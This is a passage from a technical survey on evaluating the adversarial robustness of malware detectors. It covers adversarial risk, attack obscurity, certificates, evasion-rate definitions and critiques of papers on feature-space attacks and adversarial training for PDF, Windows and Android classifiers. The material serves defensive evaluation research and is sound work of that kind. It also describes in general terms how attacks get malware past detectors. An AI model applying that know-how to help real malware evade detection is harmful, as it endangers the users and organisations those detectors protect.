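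The allowed changes also need to be specified. *EXE-Bench* (2026), by Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, compares 30 Windows malware detectors. The attacker may overwrite an obsolete header or insert new content, as long as the program still works. The attacker sees the detector's score for each altered version and gets at most 500 queries per attack.

The experimenter then attacks every malicious test file that the detector catches. Files that it misses unaltered count as lost from the start. If several attacks are available, a file counts as lost when any of them succeeds:

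$$\hat R_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}}\; \mathbf{1}\{f(a(z_i)) = 0\}$$

Here $m$ is the number of malicious test files and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attacks, including the trivial one that leaves the file unchanged. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist of common mistakes, recommends taking the worst case for each example in this way. Suppose two attacks each get 40 of 100 files past the detector, and only 10 files evade it under both attacks. An adversary with both attacks gets 70 files through, but reporting only the best single attack would put the risk at 40%.

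The last step is to plot the risk against the attack budget, for example by recording the smallest successful change for each file. If a detector misses one of five files before any change, misses three others after 3, 8 and 20 added features, and always detects the fifth, the measured risk is 20% with no budget, 40% at 3 features, 60% at 8 and 80% at 20. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tests image classifiers with attacks that search for the smallest successful change, because the curves of two classifiers can cross. Moving the budget away from its usual value shifted 17 defenses on CIFAR-10 by at least five places in the ranking. The curves of the two most robust detectors in EXE-Bench also cross. A tree classifier on EMBER features does slightly better overall, but a neural network does better once the attacker has inserted a few megabytes.

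A small budget keeps an altered image looking the same to a person. Malware has no comparable reason to keep changes small. Attackers already encrypt and repack whole files, and a program with 1,000 changed bytes is still malware if it works as the attacker intended. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point but still reports success by the number of bytes changed, because its attacks on undefended models always succeed eventually. The budget then measures how hard the attack is, and real attackers can exceed it.

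### Why attacks understate the risk

For a linear detector under an additive attack, sorting the weights is enough to find the worst version of a program. Most detectors have no such shortcut. If a program lacks 1,000 features and the attacker may add any ten of them, there are about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ combinations. Scoring all of them for that one program, at a million per second, would take about eight billion years.

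Attackers of neural networks avoid trying every combination by following the gradient, which measures how the score responds to a small change in each input. This works on feature vectors, but the step from file to features is usually not differentiable, as the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (2021) explains, so an attack on the file itself can hardly use the gradient directly. The attacker has to use guided trial and error instead and cannot be sure of finding the worst version.

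Uesato and colleagues call the risk measured with a particular attack the surrogate adversarial risk. They define a model's obscurity to that attack as

$$\text{obscurity} = R_{\text{adv}} - \hat R_{\text{adv}}$$

or the true risk minus the measured one. An ordinary test error can be too high or too low by chance, and over many test sets these errors average out. Obscurity cannot be negative, because an attack that stays within the allowed changes can miss successful versions but cannot invent them.

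How large can it be? Uesato and colleagues took defenses for image classifiers from 2017 and attacked them again with stronger methods. The results are history now, but they give an idea of the scale:

| Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Denoising network | 75% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves images toward typical ones) | 75% | under 10% |
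| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 47% | 47% |

PixelDefend uses a denoising network to clean each image before it reaches the classifier. Its measured risk was 25% and its true risk was over 90%, so its obscurity, the gap between the two, was at least 65 points. The original evaluation used a transfer attack prepared against the classifier without the denoiser. When Uesato and colleagues attacked the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to zero.

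For adversarial training, a second attack that doesn't use gradients succeeded on only 0.2% of the images after the gradient attack had failed on them. Agreement between two such different methods is decent evidence of low obscurity, though both could still be missing the same versions.

Some failures of the search are visible in the results. According to the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, attack success should rise with the budget, multi-step attacks should beat single-step attacks, and doubling the number of steps should make no further difference. Direct attacks should also beat transfer attacks and random noise. The paper also warns that a worthless defense could pass all of these tests.

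The estimate also depends on which software library runs the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a comparison of 102 attacks on image classifiers. The comparison scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that any attack in the pool achieves. One well-known gradient attack scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another, because of details such as the number of restarts. The same classifier would have appeared much more robust to an experimenter who used the second library.

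Scionis and colleagues go further by combining attacks, taking the smallest successful change that any of them finds for each image. Allowing more queries brings the combination closer to the best result of the whole pool. This is progress on the problem that Uesato and colleagues described, but the pool's best result still gives only a lower bound on adversarial risk, and nobody knows how far that bound is from the true worst case.

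### When the allowed set contains impossible files

*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) attributes the error in a measured risk to three compromises. The experimenter replaces the changes that matter with a set that is easier to compute, the count of errors with a smooth loss, and an exact search with an approximate one. When there are many classes, an attack can raise the smooth loss without causing a misclassification. With only two classes and a single score, the version of a malware file with the highest loss also has the lowest malware score, so this part of the error should mostly disappear for malware detectors.

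For images, the computable set is usually too small. It leaves out rotations, for example, so the measured risk is too low. A set of malware feature vectors can be too large because it may contain vectors that no working malware has, and counting those as successful attacks makes the measured risk too high.

The classifiers in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) take a vector of 3,514 ones and zeros that record which structural elements a PDF contains. Under a gradient attack that could change any of these values, they caught 0.62% of the altered vectors on average. When the experimenters turned the vectors into actual PDFs, the figure rose to 94.25%, largely because the attack had often broken the malicious content. Even an exact search doesn't solve this problem if it allows changes that break the malware. For classifiers made of decision trees, an optimization program looked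 for the fewest feature changes that would evade detection. At most 15 were enough for each of 3,416 malicious PDFs, but none of the resulting files was still malicious, because the changes had deleted the exploit.

The figure of about 6% understates the true risk. The same paper also reports an attack that mutated real PDFs and used a sandbox to check that they stayed malicious. With between three days and two weeks per classifier, this attack got all of the roughly 500 malicious files past four of the classifiers, three of which the gradient attack had also targeted. Converting the gradient attack's vectors into files had removed successes that no working malicious file could reproduce, but it couldn't add the working evasive files that the attack had never searched for.

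The two errors partly or fully offset each other, and the measured risk does not show which is larger. Suppose a feature-space attack succeeds on 500 of 1,000 malicious files, but only 300 of those have a working version that evades the detector. If the attack also missed 100 files that do have one, the true number is 400 and the measured risk is too high. If it missed 400, the true number is 700 and the same measured risk is too low.

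A feature-space result is therefore generally neither a lower nor an upper bound on the risk from working files. It becomes a lower bound if someone builds the altered files, confirms that they work, and counts only those that still evade the detector. It is an upper bound, as before, only if the set is complete and the search is either exhaustive or replaced by a proof. Most published feature-space attacks meet neither condition. In the study by Li, Akil and Bertino, one undefended detector missed 100% of the tested malware under a feature-space attack and 13% under an attack on working files. The 13% is a lower bound on the risk from working files, but the 100% doesn't show how much higher that risk is. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) favors searching among real programs, which avoids impossible files but still leaves the search incomplete.

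### Bracketing the true risk

Attacks can show that a file is vulnerable, but not that it is safe. A certificate, which comes from a mathematical analysis of the detector, shows that a file is safe from every allowed change. Attacks therefore give a lower bound on the true risk, and certificates give an upper bound. If attacks succeed on 60% of the malicious files and certificates cover 25%, the risk is between 60% and 75%. The remaining 15% of files have neither a successful attack nor a certificate, and better attacks or proofs can show whether they are vulnerable or safe.

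Both figures must refer to the same detector, threshold, files and allowed changes. No file should appear on both lists. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that a valid counterexample within the certified limit contradicts the guarantee. An overlap would therefore mean a mistake in the proof, in its implementation, or in the check that the altered file obeys the rules.

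The PDF classifiers show how wide or narrow a bracket can be. A PDF is a tree of objects, and in this test the attacker may insert anything at all under one of the branches directly below the root. The table gives the share of malicious files that survived a gradient attack and the share with a certificate:

| Training method | Survived the attack | Certified | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
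| Ordinary | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 84.6% | 0% | 15.4% to 100% |
| Designed for certificates | 99.97% | 91.86% | 0.03% to 8.14% |

Judged by the attack alone, adversarial training would look like a large improvement over ordinary training, but the certificates cannot confirm any of that improvement. This doesn't prove that the classifier is vulnerable, since the analysis behind the certificates overestimates what an attacker can do. But the attack results suggest that the attack's search was weak. When the attacker could insert content under 41 branches instead of one, the measured risk fell from 15.4% to 12.7%, and with all 42 branches it fell to 5.3%. The true risk cannot fall when the attacker gains options. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* points out that the attack could have reused its single-branch solutions, which would have kept the measured risk at 15.4% or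 more.

These brackets apply to feature vectors. The upper limit of 8.14% also applies to working PDFs if the permitted vectors include every vector that such an insertion could produce. The lower limits do not apply to PDFs, because the attack in this test edited only vectors.

### Sampling error

On a fixed test set, the share of files that an attack defeats is an exact count. Sampling error comes in when one uses it to estimate the share among all malware of the same kind. In the earlier example, 81% of 1,000 malicious files got past the detector under attack. The usual 95% margin for such a figure is

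$$\pm\, 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.81 \times 0.19}{1000}} \approx \pm\, 0.024$$

or about 2.4 percentage points. The formula assumes that the files are independent. Malware comes in families of near-copies, so the real margin is probably wider.

Even so, the margin is small next to the error from a weak search. The obscurity of PixelDefend was at least 65 points, about 27 times the margin. Using 4,000 files shrinks the margin to 1.2 points but doesn't reduce the search error, because an attack that misses most of the vulnerable files will miss about the same proportion of them in the larger set. A narrow confidence interval around a surrogate risk can therefore be seriously misleading, because it describes only how precisely the experimenter knows the success rate of one attack. An experimenter with 1,000 files and some spare computing time is likely to learn more from a second kind of attack than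 from another 3,000 files.

The margin matters more when the test set is small. If an attack defeats 13% of 54 files, the same formula gives a margin of about 9 points either way. The formula is rather crude for so few files, but it shows the approximate size of the margin.

### Why published figures are hard to compare

In the earlier example of 1,000 malicious files, the detector caught 950, and an attack got 760 of those past it. Dividing 760 by 950 gives an evasion rate of 80%. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack on Windows detectors, uses this definition and calls it the most common one. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) divides by all the files submitted to the classifier, which would give 76% here if only the 760 count as successes. The adversarial risk on malware is 81%, because it also counts the 50 files the detector missed before the attack.

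These differences are small because the detector's initial detection rate is high, and they grow as that rate falls. Other choices of denominator can distort the estimate more. *Explainability-Guided Adversarial Attacks on Transformer-Based Malware Detectors Using Control Flow Graphs* (2026) reports that its best attack succeeded in 69.88% of all attempts on average, and in up to 97% when files that the attack could not improve were left out. The higher figure excludes files because they resisted the attack, so it is of little use to a defender estimating how much malware would get through.

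The detection threshold also changes the result. A stricter limit on false positives raises the score needed to flag a file, so an attacker has to lower the score by less. In the study by Li, Akil and Bertino, a feature-space attack got 40% of the tested malware past one of the defended detectors at a 0.5% false positive rate, 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. An evasion rate is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate.

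Estimates of adversarial risk also depend on attack effort, which the estimates themselves don't show. EXE-Bench allows 500 queries, while the attack on real PDFs ran for days. Cinà and colleagues complain that some attacks restart internally or tune their own settings, and so use more computation than the stated limit suggests. Even detectors in the same comparison sometimes face different levels of effort. Ponte and colleagues lacked the resources to attack their certifiable models directly, so they tested these models only with files prepared against other detectors. They acknowledge that this may favor the certifiable models.

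Comparing evasion rates can also make a detector look more robust because it catches fewer files. Suppose detector A catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and detector B catches only the 600 most blatant of those 900. An attack evades A on 60 of the blatant files and 240 of the other 300, and it evades B on 90 files. The evasion rate is 33% for A and 15% for B, even though A misses fewer of the 600 files that both detectors caught before the attack.

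| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion rate on the files it detects itself | 33% | 15% |
| Evasion rate on the 600 files both detect | 10% | 15% |
| Adversarial risk on all 1,000 files | 40% | 49% |

B looks more robust in the first row only because it had already missed the files that are easiest to disguise. Li, Akil and Bertino avoid this bias by attacking only the files that every detector in the comparison catches at the given false positive rate (the common malware set), so all the evasion rates have the same denominator.

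The weakest detector largely determines the common set. With nine detectors, the set shrank to between 54 and 541 files, depending on the month and the false positive rate. The dataset has 1,337 malicious files for the month that left 54. The remaining files are the easiest to recognize as malware, so the evasion rates probably understate how well the attack would do against everything a good detector catches. Adding a detector also changes the set, so figures from two papers are still not comparable. Adversarial risk over all malicious files has neither problem, and it ranks A and B correctly in the example, but it mixes the effect of the attack with ordinary misses. It seems best to report both adversarial risk and the evasion rate on the common set.

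### A transfer attack on EMBER2018

*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026), by Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, has several of these problems. They attacked a random forest trained on part of EMBER2018, a later release of the EMBER dataset, with each file reduced to 30 numbers. A forest has no gradient, so they trained a neural network to reproduce its classifications, altered feature vectors to fool the network, and tested those vectors on the forest. They used a one-step attack, which computes the gradient once and moves every feature by the full budget, and an iterative attack, which takes ten smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time.

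The one-step attack reached a success rate of 52.9% with a budget of 0.15 standard deviations per feature, while the iterative attack peaked at 45.2% with a budget of 0.20. Alevcan and colleagues conclude that iterative attacks adapt too closely to the imitation network and that simple attacks transfer better.

"Success" in this study means any error by the forest on an altered vector, whether the file is malicious or harmless. At the budget of 0.15, the forest's accuracy is 47.1%, and the success rate is the remaining 52.9%. That rate includes the 11.8% of files that the forest got wrong before any attack, as well as harmless files altered until the forest flagged them, which malware authors have no reason to do. The detection rate is more informative. It fell from 89.3% to 47.5%, so the forest lost about 47% of the malware it had originally caught.

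With 1,195 test files, sampling error is under 3 points, so chance in the choice of files is unlikely to explain the one-step attack's lead over the iterative attack. The cause is less clear, but the iterative attack's changes were 21% smaller on average at the same nominal budget. At a budget of 0.10, the one-step attack succeeded 45.4% of the time and the iterative attack 36.2%. The iterative changes at that budget were about as large as one-step changes at 0.075, where the one-step attack succeeded 38.9% of the time. Comparing changes of similar size therefore reduces the lead from 9.2 points to 2.7.

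The explanation also requires the iterative attack to do better than the one-step attack against the imitation network, but the published figures don't show this. Alevcan and colleagues report a transfer score, which is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the network. Dividing the forest success rates by these scores gives a success rate on the network of about 66% for both attacks at all eight budgets. This constant rate also conflicts with their statement that success on the network rises with the budget. Either the scores contain a mistake, or the iterative attack did no better on the network than the one-step attack.

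The comparison can't establish how robust the forest is, because both attacks searched for the worst vector for a different model, one that reached only 74% accuracy on the test files. The one-step attack's success also fell slightly when the budget grew from 0.15 to 0.20, although every vector allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. Keeping the most damaging vector for each file, over both attacks and all budgets up to the limit, would remove this drop and might raise the total well above 52.9%. Attacking the forest's scores directly, which needs no gradient, might raise it further.

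The 52.9% figure is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the risk from working files. Alevcan and colleagues call their results an upper-bound estimate of transferability because they did not turn the altered vectors back into programs, and some or all of the successful vectors may correspond to no working malware. But the weak search may also have missed vectors that would succeed, which would make the estimate too low.

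## Experiments that attack feature vectors

### Training against the worst vector

Altering a feature vector takes a fraction of a second, so a developer can do it during training as well as afterwards. The Flash study added one batch of altered vectors to its training set and trained again. Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware*, instead generated new altered vectors at every training step, aimed at the network as it stood at that moment. They took this method, min-max training, from image recognition and adapted it to malware features that are either present or absent. The network's parameters $\theta$ should solve

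$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x' \in A(x_i)} L(\theta, x', y_i)$$

where $L$ is the loss on the vector $x'$ with label $y_i$. The maximum is the attacker's search for the worst allowed vector, and the minimum is the developer's attempt to adjust the network to the vectors it turns up. For a harmless file, $A(x_i)$ contains only the original vector. For malware, it contains every vector that keeps the existing features and adds any others.

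The data were 38,000 Windows programs, half of them malicious, with 22,761 features. Each feature records whether a program calls a particular Windows function. A program that calls 100 of them has $2^{22{,}661}$ allowed vectors, so training has to rely on an approximate search. Al-Dujaili and colleagues tried four searches, which all follow the gradient for 50 steps but convert it into ones and zeros in different ways. They then ran every attack against every network, along with an older attack from outside the min-max framework. The table gives the share of malicious test files that got through for some of the combinations:

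| Search used in training | Unaltered files | Randomized rounding attack | One-feature-per-step attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1% | 99.7% | 41.7% | 99.7% |
| Deterministic rounding | 6.4% | 21.1% | 27.4% | 99.2% |
| Randomized rounding | 5.7% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 35.0% |
| One feature per step | 7.6% | 99.5% | 7.9% | 98.6% |

Every network resists the attack it was trained on, but that doesn't reliably predict how well it resists the others. The one-feature-per-step search can add at most 50 features, which probably explains why training on it gave no protection against attacks that add more. The network trained on randomized rounding did best. Its miss rate was at most 7.0% under the paper's own four attacks but rose to 35.0% under the older attack. Its adversarial risk on malware is therefore at least 35%, and its risk gap is at least 29 points, compared with at least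 91 points for the network without adversarial training.

This improvement raised the empirical risk only slightly, from 8.1% to 8.7%. The false positive rate rose more, from 8.2% to 11.8%. Both false positive rates are far above the 0.1% target for production systems, and a threshold strict enough to meet that target would make both networks easier to evade.

### A bound on the risk gap

*Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness* (Doan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) proves a bound on the gap between empirical and adversarial risk. Its detector is a Bayesian neural network, which keeps several sets of parameters instead of one and averages their predictions. During training, an extra term pushes the sets apart, in the hope that a change that evades detection with one set will not evade it with the others.

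Let $p_\theta(c \mid x)$ be the probability that the network with parameters $\theta$ assigns to class $c$ (malicious or harmless) for the vector $x$, and let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the altered vector that an attack produces from $x$. Then

$$|R_{\text{adv}} - R| \le \tau, \qquad \tau = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[r_\theta]\big)\right]$$

$$r_\theta = \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, \log p_\theta(c \mid x_{\text{adv}})$$

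Here $R$ is the empirical risk and $R_{\text{adv}}$ is the risk on the altered vectors. $r_\theta$ compares the network's predictions before and after the attack. It is zero if the network assigns the original and the altered vector to the same class with certainty, and negative otherwise. The inner average $\mathbb{E}_\theta$ is over the sets of parameters. The exponential turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the outer average is over the training examples. A small $\tau$ therefore means the network makes confident predictions that are nearly the same for both vectors.

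The proof treats the network's verdict as a random draw. If the network gives a file a 70% probability of being malicious, it calls the file malicious 70% of the time. Draw a verdict $y_1$ for the original vector and, independently, a verdict $y_2$ for the altered one. If one is right and the other wrong, they must differ, so the difference between the two error rates can't exceed the probability that $y_1 \neq y_2$. That probability is

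$$1 - \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, p_\theta(c \mid x_{\text{adv}})$$

The rest uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. If we write $p_\theta(c \mid x_{\text{adv}})$ as the exponential of its logarithm, the inequality implies that the sum is at least $\exp(r_\theta)$. We get $\tau$ by applying the inequality again to the average over $\theta$ and then averaging over the examples.

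A few hypothetical malicious files show how the bound behaves for a single network:

| Probability of "malicious", original | Probability of "malicious", altered | Difference in risk | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The second row describes a successful attack, where the bound is correct but useless because it allows a gap of 90 points. The proof doesn't require adversarial training, so the inequality holds for every network, including one that fails on almost every altered file. Training matters only because it can make $\tau$ smaller. Doan and colleagues minimize a simpler quantity that lies above $\tau$, which becomes the usual loss on altered examples when they replace the network's prediction on $x$ with the true label. The bound is therefore a reason to use adversarial training,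 but it doesn't guarantee that the training will succeed. Doan and colleagues write that the risk on altered examples is now the same as on ordinary ones, which "eliminates" the vulnerability. This would follow only if $\tau$ were close to zero.

Even a small $\tau$ would cover only the training examples and the altered vectors that one attack made from them. Robustness may not carry over to new files, as happened with new images on CIFAR-10. The bound also does not account for any obscurity of the attack.

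The last row of the table shows another limit. A real detector compares the score with a threshold instead of drawing its verdict at random. With a threshold of 0.5, the attack in that row turns a detected file into a missed one. The gap for the file is then 1, twice the value of $\tau$. For a single network with this threshold, the gap provably never exceeds $2\tau$, but detectors usually need a much stricter threshold to keep false alarms down.

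The bound also doesn't explain why a Bayesian network should be more robust than an ordinary one, because the same argument works with a single set of parameters. The evidence for that advantage has to come from the experiments.

### Does robustness to vectors carry over to files?

Doan and colleagues argue that training on altered feature vectors is enough to protect against altered programs. They rely on Pierazzi and colleagues' result that a problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack does. Their argument holds only if the allowed feature vectors include the vector of every allowed program.

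Doan and colleagues say that the rules for files are at least as strict as the rules for vectors. This is true in one sense, since a program has to run and a vector doesn't. But their experiments restrict vectors in a different way, by letting each of 2,381 numbers move up or down by at most a fixed limit, such as 0.1. An attacker can change a malware file so that it still works but a few of its features move much further than that. For example, adding a large section changes the file's size, section data and byte frequencies. Whether these changes stay within the limit depends on how the developer scaled the features and how much the attacker adds.

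The permitted vectors also include many that no program could have, such as ones whose byte frequencies don't add up to 100%. Neither set contains the other, so robustness to the vectors doesn't imply robustness to the files. The argument would be sound if the rule for permitted vectors were derived by working out how far each possible file change can move each feature.

It also requires the detector to withstand every allowed vector. At the larger budgets, a single attack got most of the SOREL-20M malware past the networks.

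### Detection as the budget grows

Doan and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one after adversarial training of both. They attacked malware from SOREL-20M and EMBER with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient and stays within the budget. Against the Bayesian network, the attack averages the gradient over the sets of parameters, so it is adaptive. The table gives the percentage of malware detected at each budget:

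| Data and network | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOREL-20M, ordinary | 95.38 | 93.31 | 89.92 | 47.74 | 17.34 | 13.3 |
| SOREL-20M, Bayesian | 95.52 | 94.20 | 90.53 | 62.86 | 25.42 | 23.10 |
| EMBER, ordinary | 86.88 | 82.44 | 79.48 | 64.00 | 51.32 | 42.77 |
| EMBER, Bayesian | 89.17 | 86.73 | 84.79 | 78.03 | 63.06 | 52.63 |

On SOREL-20M, the two networks miss almost the same share of unaltered malware. At a budget of 0.1, the measured gap on malware is 48 points for the ordinary network and 33 for the Bayesian one, a clear advantage that does not appear in the test on unaltered files. At 0.3, the gaps are 82 and 72 points. The Bayesian network is still better, but it misses more than three quarters of the malware.

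The SOREL-20M networks detect more malware than the EMBER networks when the malware is unaltered and at a budget of 0.05, but less from 0.1 onwards. Someone who tested only at 0.05 would conclude that both SOREL-20M networks had almost no gap between empirical and adversarial risk.

In a separate test on a Bayesian network, Doan and colleagues also used a single-step attack. At a budget of 0.3, the network detected 92.20% of the malware under this attack, compared with 30.79% under projected gradient descent, which takes multiple steps. They take the first figure as evidence that robustness carries over to other attacks. But both attacks may choose from the same set of vectors, and projected gradient descent found evasive vectors for 69% of the malware. The single-step attack missed most of these, so an evaluation that relied on it would have understated the risk by at least 61 points.

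Doan and colleagues also tested their detectors on malware that someone had altered as files. Set A contains 7,137 malicious programs, each with 100,000 identical bytes added in a new section. Set B contains 1,001 altered programs, released as feature vectors, that other researchers had made with a stronger attack. The detection rates were:

| Detector | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 92.5% | 11.2% |
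| Ordinary network | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Bayesian network | 72.5% | 83.1% |
| Ordinary network, adversarial training | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| Bayesian network, adversarial training | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The 99.9% is weaker support than it looks for the claim that robustness carries over from vectors to files, because neither attack was adaptive. Every program in Set A got the same padding, whatever the detector, and Set B came out in 2021, before the new networks existed. Doing well against one such attack doesn't guarantee doing well against another. The decision trees, which had no adversarial training, match the adversarially trained ordinary network on Set A but miss almost nine files in ten on Set B. Nobody tried to find an attack that would make the Bayesian network fail as badly.

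The two sets show that adversarial training on feature vectors can help against some real file changes that the training never included. However, the 0.1% of files that evaded detection is only a lower bound on the adversarial risk on this malware.

### Eight Android detectors under a stronger attack

Gradient attacks work with continuous numbers, but features like Drebin's are binary, so an attack may produce a value such as 0.3 that has to be rounded to 0 or 1. Careless rounding can undo the attack and make the detector look robust. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, developed a rounding method that makes the attack's changes one at a time, starting with the largest, and stops as soon as the detector classifies the vector as benign. With this method, a well-known gradient attack on an undefended network had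 an evasion rate of 100%, compared with 49% for the better of the two usual rounding methods.

They then built the rounding into a new attack, σ-binary, designed to change as few features as possible. They tried it on eight detectors trained on Malscan, a collection of 23,196 Android apps from 2011 to 2018. Each detector used the 10,000 most frequent Drebin features. One had no defense, and four had an adversary detector, a second model that flags vectors that look manipulated. Two used adversarial training, one with the randomized rounding of Al-Dujaili and colleagues and the other with a mixture of attacks. The eighth, PAD-SMA from Li and colleagues' *PAD*, combines an adversary detector with adversarial training.

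| Defense | Evasion, up to 10 changes | Evasion, up to 50 changes | Evasion, no limit | False positives, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.13% |
| Adversary detector only (four models) | 91.20–97.45% | 100% | 100% | 4.28–10.63% |
| Randomized rounding | 51.35% | 92.01% | 99.45% | 6.45% |
| Mixture of attacks | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% | 9.61% |
| PAD-SMA | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% | 10.43% |

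The four adversary detectors added essentially no protection. Half of the successful attacks on these models needed no more than four changes, the same as for the undefended network. Adversarial training made evasion harder, with a median of 10 to 30 changes, but almost all the malware evaded detection when the attack had no limit.

In earlier tests, PAD-SMA's accuracy stayed above 83.45% under 15 gradient attacks with no limit on the number of changes, an evasion rate of at most 16.55%. The new figure is 78 points higher. Some of the difference could come from retraining the detector, but Jafari and Shameli-Sendi also ran several attacks against their own copy of it. With no limit on changes, the evasion rate was 37% for the gradient attack mentioned above, even with the better rounding. It was 67% for an attack that imitates harmless apps, 80% for the best version of projected gradient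 descent and 95% for σ-binary. The choice of attack alone changed the measured risk by almost 58 points.

Whether the attack also targeted the adversary detector mattered even more. When σ-binary targeted only PAD-SMA's malware classifier, it fooled the classifier for every app, but the adversary detector flagged nearly all the altered vectors and only 3.32% evaded both models. When the attack targeted both models, the rate rose to 94.56%. PAD-SMA may still be useful against attackers who don't know about the adversary detector. But the 3.32% figure badly understates adversarial risk, and the 99.9% detection rates on Doan and colleagues' two sets of files could be similarly misleading.

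The main drawback of these defenses is more false alarms. PAD-SMA has more than triple the false positive rate of the undefended network, and its overall error on unaltered apps is 5.6%, up from 2.6%. The table doesn't compare the detectors at a fixed false positive rate, so some of the apparent benefit of adversarial training may come from flagging more apps in general. This is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the evasion rates at ten changes are so far apart.

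### When adversarial training narrows the gap

Each experiment so far tests adversarial training on one kind of model. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) varied the conditions systematically in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, using a framework they call Rubik. They used two collections of Android apps, one of about 150,000 and one of about 323,000, and two sets of features: the 10,000 most distinctive Drebin features and a vector of 379. They tested a linear model, a decision tree and a neural network. They also varied the attack used in training, its budget and the share of training malware that it altered.

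A full factorial design, which tries every combination of factors, would have needed 26,880 models. Training just over 1,000 took more than six months, so Bostani and colleagues varied some factors and held the others constant. The main experiment on budgets used 480 models (two collections, two feature sets, three classifiers, two training attacks and 20 budgets), always with half of the training malware altered. This design can show how the budget interacts with the classifier, but not whether a large budget would work better with a larger share of altered malware, because no experiment varied both the budget and the share.

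They tested the trained detectors on 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught, using two attacks that respect the limits on real code changes. PK-Greedy knows everything about the detector, while EvadeDroid sees only its verdicts. Each attack had the same budget in testing as the detector had faced in training. To compare detectors with different starting points, Bostani and colleagues calculated

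$$R_{\text{rel}} = \frac{R_h - R_v}{100 - R_v} \times 100$$

where $R_v$ is the percentage of attacked apps that the model detects without adversarial training and $R_h$ the percentage it detects with it. If training raises detection under attack from 20% to 60%, it has closed half of the remaining shortfall, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 50%. On apps that the detector originally caught, the shortfall is the evasion rate, so this is a measure of how much of the gap training removes.

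A further experiment on the smaller collection compared different training attacks. Two of them, projected gradient descent and the saliency attack, edit vectors without regard to real code. The saliency attack tends to stop closer to the decision boundary. The table gives the detection under attack that training added, in percentage points, and the F1 score on unaltered apps, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct:

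| Classifier and features | Attack in training (budget) | Gain against PK-Greedy | Gain against EvadeDroid | F1 before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Drebin | Projected gradient descent (50) | 32.6 | 27.6 | 88.9 → 89.7 |
| Neural network, Drebin | Saliency attack (50) | 59.3 | 48.4 | 88.9 → 89.0 |
| Neural network, Drebin | PK-Greedy (50) | 63.6 | 0.3 | 88.9 → 89.1 |
| Neural network, short vector | EvadeDroid (50) | 86.0 | 84.8 | 82.8 → 82.3 |
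| Linear model, Drebin | Projected gradient descent (100) | 46.1 | 49.0 | 86.1 → 72.6 |
| Linear model, short vector | Projected gradient descent (25) | 74.9 | 71.2 | 71.3 → 51.8 |
| Linear model, short vector | PK-Greedy (25) | 35.1 | 19.6 | 71.3 → 70.9 |

The neural networks became more robust with almost no loss of performance on unaltered apps, while the linear models lost a lot for similar gains. If the linear model on the short vector detected 90% of malware both before and after training, the drop in F1 from 71.3 to 51.8 would mean going from about 0.7 false alarms for each correct one to about 1.75. A linear model has only one weight per feature, so unlike a neural network, it can't ignore a harmless feature in malware and still count it fully as a sign of harmlessness elsewhere.

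Training on realistic alterations kept every classifier's F1 score close to its original value, but it didn't always make the classifier robust to other attacks. The clearest case is the network in the third row, which gained 63.6 points against the attack it had trained on but almost nothing against EvadeDroid. Training on the saliency attack, whose alterations may not be possible in real code, protected the network nearly as well against PK-Greedy and far better against EvadeDroid. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether training requires realistic examples, and Bostani and colleagues conclude that it depends on the features and the classifier.

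EvadeDroid's success also shows that an attack with full knowledge of a detector isn't necessarily the worst case. PK-Greedy uses more information about the detector, but the two attacks can make different code changes, and EvadeDroid evaded many of the networks more easily.

Stronger training attacks and larger budgets didn't reliably help either. In half of 240 comparisons on the smaller collection, models trained on the weaker saliency attack were more robust than those trained on projected gradient descent. Raising the training budget from 100 features to as many as 800 brought little or no benefit and sometimes reduced robustness. Altering a larger share of the training malware was more effective for neural networks, though it further reduced the accuracy of the linear models.

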